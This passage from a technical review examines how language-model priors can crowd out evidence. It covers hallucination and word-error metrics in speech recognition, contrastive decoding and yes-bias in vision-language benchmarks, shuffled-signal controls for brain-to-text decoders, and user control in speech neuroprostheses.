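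Conversely, a recogniser with a higher WER can hallucinate less often. In the same study, Canary-1B-Flash had a WER of 110.5% and hallucinated in 30.4% of excerpts, while Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 74.2% and hallucinated in 43.8%. Canary-1B-Flash got stuck in loops more often, which may explain its higher WER. Formatting differences can also raise WER. Atwany and colleagues found that, on air-traffic recordings, writing "23" where the reference had "two three" counted as an error.

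Counting only insertions doesn't solve the problem. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) examined 495 words that Whisper large-v3 inserted into transcripts of Indian-accented speech. About 43% belonged to loops, 48% were function words such as "the", and 9% were invented content. In another test, with parts of the audio silenced, loops made up 86% of the 51,797 words that Whisper-small inserted.

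An insertion count can also miss invented content. In one example from Ginjala and colleagues, "you should just grow sea monkeys" became "we should just go and see what happens". The scoring program counts four substitutions and two insertions, so most of the invented phrase is counted as substitutions.

### A more useful error table

The next table sorts errors by what a reader would need to know. All the examples are possible transcripts of "Ailsa kept the bees in the old barn".

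| Kind of error | Transcript | What the program counts | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported phrase, added | Ailsa kept the bees in the old barn thank you | 2 insertions | 25% |
| Unsupported phrase, replacing speech | Ailsa kept an eye on the old barn | 3 substitutions | 37.5% |
| Repetition | Ailsa kept the bees in the old barn the old barn the old barn | 6 insertions | 75% |
| Omission | Ailsa kept the bees | 4 deletions | 50% |
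| Sound-alike that changes the meaning | Ailsa kept the keys in the old barn | 1 substitution | 12.5% |
| Minor wrong word | Ailsa kept the bees in an old barn | 1 substitution | 12.5% |

The sound-alike has one of the lowest error rates in the table, but it could do more harm than the repetition, which any reader would notice. It needs its own row because researchers disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Barański and colleagues' annotators would not have marked "keys" as a hallucination, since it sounds like "bees", yet the error is typical of evidence neglect. *MondegreensEval* tests for such errors with 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same but differ in meaning.

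Omissions may need two rows, one for ordinary missing words and one for transcripts that miss most of the recording, which Kuang and colleagues treat as a separate failure. For repetitions, it helps to count the affected recordings as well as the extra words, so that one transcript with 500 insertions doesn't dominate the comparison.

Software can find some of these errors. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) measures how often five-word sequences recur, which catches loops, and how many characters the transcript contains per second of audio, which catches text too long for anyone to have spoken. Recordings without speech provide another simple test because, as *AURA* (2026) points out, their correct transcript is empty, so any words in the output are unsupported. But that test can't detect a phrase that replaces real speech.

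Unsupported phrases within speech are much harder to find automatically. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that mainly flagged transcripts with no four consecutive words in common with the reference. Of 301 flagged transcripts from two recognisers, another language model judged only nine to be fluent inventions. Many of the others were short sentences with a small mistake, such as "pay" for "paid". The rule also missed inventions that shared four consecutive words with the reference.

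Language models aren't reliable detectors either. On Barański and colleagues' test set, GPT-4o mini found 63% of the Whisper large-v3 transcripts that contained hallucinations, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained any. Their human annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For now, the first two rows of the table require people to listen to a sample of the recordings.

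## Image description: telling fewer hallucinations from a shift towards "yes"

Unlike a recording, which has one correct transcript, a photograph has many good descriptions. Researchers who study vision-language models (language models that also receive an image) therefore often measure only object hallucination, which means mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. A score this narrow can improve even if the model doesn't hallucinate less. Much of the reported gain from the best-known mixing method in this field seems to come from answering "yes" more often.

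### Subtracting the prediction from a noisy image

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which runs the model twice for every token, once with the image and once with a copy covered in random noise. VCD then applies the formula of context-aware decoding, with the prediction from the noisy image in place of the prior. The usual setting is α = 1, or τ = 2, with a plausibility cutoff of 0.1.

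The method assumes that noise makes the model rely more on what it learned from text. In one example, as the researchers added noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model favoured "yellow" and "green". *MAD* (2026) gives the same rationale: a hallucinated token scores about the same with and without a clear image, so the subtraction penalises it more than a token that depends on the picture.

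### Two ways to count invented objects

The usual test of VCD is POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Each photograph comes with six questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. One version picks the absent objects at random, the "popular" version uses the most common objects in the whole collection, and the "adversarial" version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph.

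Since half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 50%. The first version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, said "yes" to at least 95% of questions about photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection, and its accuracy was between 51% and 54%.

CHAIR measures hallucination in free-form captions instead. A program finds the object names in each caption and compares them with the photograph's labels. CHAIR reports two rates, called here "wrong objects" (the share of mentioned objects that are absent) and "faulty captions" (the share of captions with at least one wrong object).

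Both rates need to be read alongside caption length. If each mention has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 23% of captions with five mentions will be faulty, and 40% of those with ten. Later sentences in a caption also tend to contain more errors. When Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", its captions averaged 64 words and 33% were faulty; when asked for "a brief description", it averaged 91 words and 63% were faulty. Recall, the share of the objects in the photograph that the caption mentions, shows whether a method avoids errors only by saying less.

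### More "yes" answers, and more invented objects

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tests VCD and a related method, self-introspective decoding (SID), which discards most of the image's tokens instead of adding noise. It compares both with two sham methods that add no information about the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other forces a "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

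The table shows results in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on photographs from two collections, COCO and GQA. The false "yes" columns give the share of questions about absent objects to which the model answered "yes". Because half the objects are absent, this share can be calculated from the published figures as the "yes" share minus the accuracy plus 50.

| Method | COCO random: accuracy | "Yes" share | False "yes" | GQA adversarial: accuracy | "Yes" share | False "yes" |
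|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | **2.1** | **80.9** | 54.0 | **23.1** |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 7.8 | 78.0 | 63.3 | 35.3 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 4.5 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| Sham: prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 2.6 | 80.5 | 55.9 | 25.4 |
| Sham: forced "yes" | **89.6** | 44.2 | 4.6 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 39.5 |

On the COCO questions, which test for object hallucination, the model said "yes" too rarely. With VCD, it recognised more of the objects that were present (85.0% instead of 76.3%), but it also claimed objects that weren't there nearly four times as often. Its accuracy still rose because the extra correct answers outweighed the extra false ones. On the GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" too often, the same shift towards "yes" lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

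The noisy image explains why the shift is towards "yes". Given only the noisy COCO images, LLaVA answered "yes" to 28.2% of questions, because the noise hid objects that it could otherwise see. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes". The banana example worked differently because the model had to name a colour, so it guessed a typical one. When asked whether an object is present, the model can answer "no" if it can't see the object.

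Forcing "yes" in close cases gave higher accuracy and fewer false "yes" answers than VCD on the COCO questions. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, even the prompt raised accuracy on these questions more than VCD did, by 3.5 points compared with 2.5. For each size of LLaVA, VCD raised accuracy on only two of the nine POPE subsets and lowered it on the other seven.

However, a better balance between "yes" and "no" answers doesn't explain every result. On random questions from a third collection, A-OKVQA, VCD raised the larger model's share of "yes" answers from 44.1% to 47.8%, closer to the correct 50%, but accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.7%.

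### What the cutoff does to sampling

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with ordinary sampling, which makes avoidable mistakes on yes-or-no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model is asked about a phone that isn't in the picture, and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, but sampling is wrong about one time in eleven. The cutoff removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so sampling then always answers correctly too.

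To separate this effect from that of the subtraction, the researchers sampled with the cutoff alone. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy in per cent.

| Decoding | COCO random | GQA random | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 83.8 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with the cutoff | 85.4 | 85.4 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with VCD and the cutoff | **87.8** | 86.6 | 76.4 |
| Greedy, without VCD | 87.1 | **89.4** | **80.9** |

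The cutoff accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the adversarial questions but less than half of its gain on COCO. Yin and colleagues overstate the cutoff's effect when they say it reduces sampling to greedy search. With only two possible answers, a cutoff at a tenth of the top answer's probability removes the weaker answer only if the stronger one has a probability above about 91%. In closer cases the model still samples from both, which is why greedy decoding remains well ahead on GQA.

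### How far the criticism reaches

The study covers three contrastive methods and three models released in 2023, mostly on yes-or-no questions. Similar scores also don't prove that a sham method and VCD change the same answers. In the original VCD experiments, another model, InstructBLIP, improved in a way that a shift towards "yes" can't explain. On random COCO questions, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose from 81.7% to 88.6%, while it still recognised about as many of the objects that were present.

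That gain may instead come from the choice of sampling as the baseline. On the adversarial COCO questions, VCD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 75.8% to 79.6%. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.8% for the same model with greedy decoding and no subtraction.

Yin and colleagues also tested captions. With greedy decoding, VCD increased faulty captions from 21.6% to 25.4% and wrong objects from 7.2% to 8.1%. With sampling, it increased faulty captions from 23.2% to 25.8%, while the cutoff alone reduced them to 22.4%. The results don't include recall or caption length, so the captions with VCD may simply have mentioned more objects.

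### Adding or subtracting the second prediction

A newer method tries to hide only the evidence that matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, call it visual evidence-guided decoding (VEGD). It works as follows:

1. The model processes the image and the question once. From its middle layers, the method selects six attention heads (parts of the network that control where it looks) that focus on compact areas of the image.
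2. It combines their attention into a map and covers the areas with above-average attention in a plain colour. This produces the second image.
3. While the model writes, the method directs attention in the last seven layers to the same areas of both images.
4. At each token, it measures how far apart the two predictions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above, it doubles the scores from the intact image and subtracts those from the covered one, as VCD does. Below 0.5, it adds three times the covered image's scores to the intact image's.

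The switch avoids penalising words that both images support, such as "a" or "the". The next table shows results for captions of up to 128 tokens. All figures except length are percentages.

| Model | Decoding | Faulty captions | Wrong objects | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sampling | 53.0 | 15.6 | 71.1 | 97.6 |
| | VCD | 58.8 | 16.0 | 75.9 | 97.7 |
| | VEGD | **48.4** | **14.3** | **78.6** | 100.8 |
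| InstructBLIP-7B | Sampling | 56.6 | 16.4 | 68.0 | 101.1 |
| | VCD | 56.8 | 16.8 | **72.3** | 100.4 |
| | VEGD | **46.0** | **14.0** | 69.0 | 101.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Sampling | 31.2 | 8.6 | 56.8 | 120.1 |
| | VEGD | **26.2** | **7.7** | **57.4** | 121.8 |

VCD's captions for LLaVA resemble its POPE answers. They mention more of the objects in the image, but a larger share of the captions also mention an object that isn't there. Their length hardly changes. VEGD reduced the share of such faulty captions in all 16 combinations of model and length limit, and recall fell in only one. Shorter or less complete captions therefore can't explain its gains. Some gains were tiny, though. With InternVL3-9B at the longer limit, the share of faulty captions fell from 31.8% to 31.2%, a difference of three captions out of 500.

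The baseline is again plain sampling, and VEGD makes sampling more like greedy decoding in two ways. Its cutoff removes every token with less than 40% of the top token's probability. It also adds the two predictions' scores with weights that total four, which exaggerates any preference the predictions share. If both images give two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, adding the scores changes these to about 0.84 and 0.16. The main experiments include neither greedy decoding nor the cutoff alone, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from these two changes.

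POPE results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. VEGD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy over sampling by 5.3 points on COCO, 4.6 on A-OKVQA and 4.4 on GQA. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, switching the same model from sampling to greedy decoding raised accuracy by 3.4, 4.3 and 6.0 points, respectively. The two studies' sampling scores differ by up to 5 points, so a reliable comparison would require a greedy run in the VEGD set-up.

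Li, Wang and colleagues also found a cause of hallucination that reducing the language prior may not fix. LLaVA wrongly said "yes" to 453 of 1,500 questions about absent objects. In 136 of these cases, the researchers covered the object the model had attended to most, which corrected 23.5% of those answers. Covering an equally large area elsewhere corrected only 2.2%. In such cases the model had used the image but misread it, for example by mistaking a motorcycle for a bicycle.

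### Evidence from a separate model

If the model misreads the image, a second model may catch the mistake. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, use a model of the CLIP type, which measures how well an image and a text match. Their method keeps up to three partial captions, samples three possible next sentences for each, and ranks the results by

0.01 × average log-probability + 0.99 × average image–text similarity

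The language model's score has almost no weight in this ranking, but its prior still matters because it proposes all the sentences.

With LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, this method reduced faulty captions from 44.7% with greedy decoding to 29.7%, and wrong objects from 13.1% to 8.1%. VCD barely changed the share of faulty captions (44.6%). The method's captions were slightly shorter, at 77 words instead of 80, and recall fell from 81.3% to 79.0%, but such small changes are unlikely to explain a one-third drop in faulty captions. Ranking by log-probability alone gave results close to greedy decoding, so the gain doesn't come just from having more candidates. The method's main drawback is that it takes 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 3.8 for greedy decoding and 7.3 for VCD.

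The second model doesn't have to be fully independent. When Deng and colleagues used the CLIP model whose image encoder is already part of LLaVA, 32.8% of captions were faulty, so most of the benefit remained. LLaVA's image encoder apparently captures information that the full model doesn't use when it generates captions.

Zhao and colleagues use an object detector instead. Their method, MARINE, adds the detector's list of objects to the prompt and uses the power-family formula to combine the predictions with and without the list. The prediction from the image alone is the prior. They recommend a τ between 0.3 and 0.7. At τ = 1, the model sometimes failed to follow its instructions and added irrelevant objects from the list.

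On adversarial COCO questions, MARINE raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.4% with greedy decoding to 90.2%, while its share of "yes" answers fell from 61.6% to 51.3%. These figures imply that false "yes" answers fell from 32.2% to 11.1% of questions about absent objects, while the model recognised about as many of the objects that were present (91.0% before, 91.5% after). This is a real reduction in hallucination, but the detector, DETR, was trained on COCO's own labels, so the test favours it. With a perfect list of objects, accuracy reached 96.1%.

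A later version, *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Image-Grounded Guidance* (2025), adds a second vision model that tags images. Across five vision-language models, MARINE reduced faulty captions from 11.0% with greedy decoding to 8.4%, and raised recall from 40.3% to 44.5%. VCD reduced faulty captions to 10.1%, but recall fell to 39.4%. With MARINE, however, MiniGPT-v2's faulty captions rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, although it also mentioned many more of the objects that were present.

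Evidence from a separate model therefore did better than VCD in both comparisons, but it also introduces errors of its own. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold, captions tended to mention more of the objects present but also more wrong ones. Deng and colleagues' method did worse than greedy decoding on questions about where objects are, probably because CLIP models are poor at judging spatial relations.

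### Baselines that a claimed gain should beat

- **The same model without the second prediction.** Developers should test greedy decoding and, if the new method samples, sampling with the same cutoff. A method that also sharpens the probabilities needs a baseline with an equally low temperature.
- **A lower or higher threshold for "yes".** The developer adjusts the probability at which the baseline says "yes" until its "yes" share matches the new method's, then compares accuracy. Forcing "yes" in close cases is one such adjustment, and on the random COCO questions it beat VCD with a smaller "yes" share.
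- **Captions of similar length and recall.** If the new method's captions mention fewer objects, the developer can shorten the baseline's captions until recall matches, then compare the share of wrong objects.
- **The extra evidence without mixing.** For MARINE, this means putting the detector's list in the prompt and setting τ to 1. For a method that ranks several candidates, it means ranking the same number by log-probability alone.

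Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many correct answers a method changes to wrong ones. These errors are easy to miss in overall accuracy, which rises whenever the method corrects more answers than it spoils.

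## Checking with shuffled evidence that the output depends on it

A system can write convincing text while making little use of its evidence. To check for this, a developer can swap the evidence between examples and leave everything else unchanged. For instance, the recording about the farmer's bees might be swapped with one about selling ewes. A recogniser that relies on the sound should then score badly against the original transcripts. If its average score barely changes over many such swaps, the score did not depend much on the recordings.

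Shuffled evidence is a more realistic control than random noise because it keeps all the signal's usual features and lacks only the link to the right text. The check matters most when decoding text from brain recordings, where the signal is weak and a language model alone can write plausible sentences.

### EEG decoders that did as well on noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a method that converts EEG into input for a pretrained language model. The recordings came from volunteers reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The researchers trained the system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both.

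The table shows BLEU-1 scores for two language models, BART and T5. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct text, with a penalty for short outputs.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | T5 | BART, given the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 16.64 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 15.42 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 15.95 | 39.67 |
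| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 15.54 | 39.69 |

BART scored slightly higher when it was neither trained nor tested on EEG. When a volunteer read a lukewarm film review, the version trained and tested on EEG wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". T5 scored about one point higher when trained and tested on EEG than on noise, but on a second mix of reading tasks the lead was only half a point, which could be chance.

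The last column helps explain why the problem went unnoticed. Earlier studies had tested their systems with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous word at every step, even if the system predicted a different one. This nearly tripled BART's score, with or without EEG. The correct words aren't available in real use, but according to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several systems still depend on teacher forcing in their tests.

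### BrainLLM and the style of a data set

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. *Language Generation from Human Brain Activities* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainLLM, a system that uses fMRI. A small network turns the fMRI signal into vectors, which go into the prompt of the language model Llama-2 along with the text a volunteer has just read or heard. The model then predicts what came next. BrainLLM has no mixing weight, because training determines how much the brain input affects the prediction.

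The researchers compared BrainLLM with Llama-2 given only the text, and with BrainLLM given recordings shuffled between test examples. The BLEU-1 scores below come from a later version of the paper, *BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows how much of the gain over the text-only model remained after shuffling.

| Material | Text only | Shuffled recordings | True recordings | Gain that survives shuffling |
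|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style sentences, 5 people | 24.2 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 84% |
| Spoken stories, 8 people with long recordings | 15.0 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 42% |
| Spoken stories, 28 people with short recordings | 9.5 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 75% |

On two of the three data sets, most of the gain didn't require the right recording. Ye and colleagues explain that the added vectors can learn the general style of a data set during training. Vectors that favour Wikipedia-like prose help with every Wikipedia-style sentence, even when the recording is of a different sentence.

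The true recordings still helped. BrainLLM gave the correct continuation a higher probability with the true recording than with a shuffled one in 64.9% of cases for the Wikipedia-style sentences, and in 78.9% and 66.5% for the two sets of stories. Chance would be 50%. When people compared outputs for the stories with long recordings, they preferred the output from the true recording 48.4% of the time and the output from the shuffled one 39.2% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

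The choice of control can also change which method looks better. The same researchers compared BrainLLM with a method by Tang and colleagues, in which a language model proposes continuations and the fMRI signal selects among them. Both methods reconstructed a ten-minute story. Averaged over three volunteers, BrainLLM gained 11.0 BLEU-1 points over its no-brain baseline, and the older method gained 5.0. Compared with shuffled recordings, BrainLLM gained 3.2 points and the older method 3.6. The older method's language model had been trained on stories from Reddit, so it had already learned much of the style that BrainLLM still had to learn.

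Even the gap between true and shuffled recordings may overstate what the brain signal contributes. Ye and colleagues argue that the shuffled version shows what the model would predict from the data set's style alone. But the model has no way to detect a mismatched recording, so if it uses the recording at all, it is drawn towards the wrong text, which can push its score below what style alone would achieve. Training a second version on shuffled pairs would give a fairer baseline, because that version could learn the style and learn to ignore the recordings.

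### A shortcut that shuffling can miss

A system can fail the opposite way, by depending on something real in its input that has nothing to do with brain activity. Jayalath and Parker Jones found such a shortcut in an influential 2025 method by d'Ascoli and colleagues for decoding words from magnetic brain recordings (MEG). For each word a volunteer hears, the method extracts a three-second segment of the recording, beginning when the word starts. A network then processes all the segments in a sentence together.

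Each three-second segment spans several words, so neighbouring segments share about 91% of their data on average. By lining up the shared parts, the network can infer how much later the next word began. This interval correlates closely with the word's length (0.90), which narrows down the possible words regardless of brain activity. For example, a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "something".

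To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the MEG signal with random pulses unrelated to the speech, but still cut the segments where each word actually began. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 50 most common words, where guessing would give 2%.

| Input | Words identified |
|---|---|
| MEG, whole sentence processed together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
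| MEG, each word processed separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, no overlaps | 5.8% |

The artificial signal gave almost as high an accuracy as the MEG recordings. When the network had to identify each word separately, the accuracy from MEG fell to 9.5%. The 5.8% in the last row is also above chance, perhaps because that network still processed whole sentences and could learn where in a sentence certain words tend to occur.

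The artificial signal also matched MEG on two other data sets. The original results fit this explanation too. Across the nine data sets that d'Ascoli and colleagues used, processing the words together failed to help only on the two that showed every word for the same length of time.

Shuffling the recordings between sentences would probably not have revealed the shortcut. It separates the text from both the timing and the brain activity, so accuracy would fall whichever one the network had used. The artificial signal revealed the shortcut because it kept the timing but removed the brain activity.

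The earlier system in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) carries the same risk. It also processed the words of a sentence together, and it beat a random baseline by 18 BLEU-1 points. The later study lists it among the systems that built on the affected method, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from timing. Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typing from MEG, may be less exposed, since it identified 34.9% of characters with the real signal and only 6.8% with an artificial one.

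Jayalath and Parker Jones removed the shortcut by decoding each word separately. They then added a language model and tested the system on the patient requests described earlier, in which neighbouring segments don't overlap. With five recordings per word, the word error rate was 36.6%, compared with 79.4% for the older decoder with the same language model. Retraining the older decoder without overlaps only lowered its error rate to 79.2%. The new decoder still requires the start time of each word, and the volunteer was listening to speech, not trying to produce it.

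### Giving every control its own weight

Shuffling this new decoder's predictions between words raised the word error rate from 36.6% to 88.3%. With noise in place of MEG, the rate was 97.1%. The output therefore depended heavily on the matching brain responses.

Both controls did worse than the language model alone, which had an error rate of 73.8%. The researchers had kept λ, the weight on the language model, at the 0.5 that suited the true evidence, so the wrong evidence had a strong influence. Re-tuning λ for the shuffled evidence would probably have put almost all the weight on the language model, giving an error rate near 74%. The 37-point drop from 73.8% to 36.6% is therefore a better measure of the brain signal's contribution than the 52-point drop from 88.3% to 36.6%.

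A fixed weight is right for checking whether a finished system depends on its evidence. To find out how much the evidence adds to the prior, a developer needs four results, with the settings for each tuned on development data:

1. **Prior alone.** The language model keeps the same prompt, vocabulary and length limits, but receives no evidence score.
2. **Evidence alone.** The language model's weight is zero.
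3. **Shuffled evidence with the prior.** The developer shuffles the development set too and tunes the weight on it, with ignoring the evidence as one of the options.
4. **True evidence with the prior.** The developer tunes the weight on correctly paired examples.

For a system without an adjustable weight, such as BrainLLM, retraining on shuffled pairs takes the place of tuning in the third test.

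The choice of which examples to swap also matters. If the swapped-in evidence comes from a different story, a system can do better with the true evidence just by recognising the topic. Swapping within one story, between passages of similar length, tests for more specific information. When several recordings of one word are averaged, they should be shuffled as a group. Otherwise the averaged recordings will disagree, and the shuffled evidence will be weaker as well as wrong. Repeating the shuffle several times shows how much the result varies by chance.

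| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Prior alone, shuffled evidence and true evidence all score the same | The evidence adds nothing |
| Shuffled and true evidence score the same, and both beat the prior alone | The system has learned the style or format of the data, but doesn't use the individual evidence |
| True evidence beats shuffled evidence, which beats the prior alone | Both effects are present, and only the gap between true and shuffled evidence may come from the individual evidence |
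| Shuffled evidence does worse than the prior alone | The weight is too high for wrong evidence, so the true evidence should be compared with the prior alone |
| True evidence with the prior does no better than evidence alone | The prior adds nothing, or its weight is badly set |
| True evidence beats every control, but an artificial signal with the same timing does as well | The system uses a shortcut |

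### When the prior replaces what someone meant

For people who speak through a brain implant, too much weight on the prior can change their message. Suppose a paralysed woman tries to say "Call my niece", but the signal is unclear and the device writes "Call my nurse", to which its language model assigns a higher probability. This evidence neglect is harder to catch than a mistake in a transcript, because nobody else can check what she meant and she may have no quick way to object.

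Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that language models shape what users of speech neuroprostheses "say" in ways the users can't control, and that this raises a particularly acute ethical problem for speech. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes this as shared control between the user and the system. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* adds that a device that classifies some sounds poorly needs more help from the language model, which may affect how far users can regard the words as their own. Tuning the weight to minimise the error rate can make this worse for people with weak signals, because the resulting weight usually favours the prior more when the evidence is poor.

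Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, share the concern but reply that current brain signals are too inaccurate to use alone. They say that protecting users' control need not mean restricting the language model, as long as it brings the output closer to what the user intended.

Two of them also worked on a system that supports this reply. Metzger, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, tested it with a man who could neither speak nor type. He spelled out sentences by silently trying to say code words, such as "alpha" for "a", while electrodes on the surface of his brain recorded the activity. When the system simply chose the most likely letter each time, the median character error rate was 35.1%. Restricting the output to a vocabulary of 1,152 words and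 adding language models reduced this to 6.1%, with a word error rate of 10.5%. With the vocabulary but no language model, "Do not do that again" came out as "Do no tooth at again".

Performance was much worse when the researchers replaced the letter predictions with random ones, so the language model wasn't writing the sentences by itself. But an average error rate doesn't show whether errors are more frequent in unusual messages than in common ones. The test sentences came from a collection made for assistive communication, so many were probably easy for a language model to predict. A stricter test would include unlikely messages, such as rare names and unexpected refusals, and count how often the system replaces them with something more probable.

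Sankaran and colleagues also distinguish correcting what a user has tried to say from predicting what comes next. Prediction can save time but gives the user less control, so they want users to be able to choose the balance. In legal testimony, for example, accuracy may matter much more than speed. They suggest offering likely alternatives and letting users repeat a word. A separate, reliable signal could let users approve a message before the device sends it. The man in the spelling study already used such a signal to end each sentence, by attempting to squeeze his right hand.
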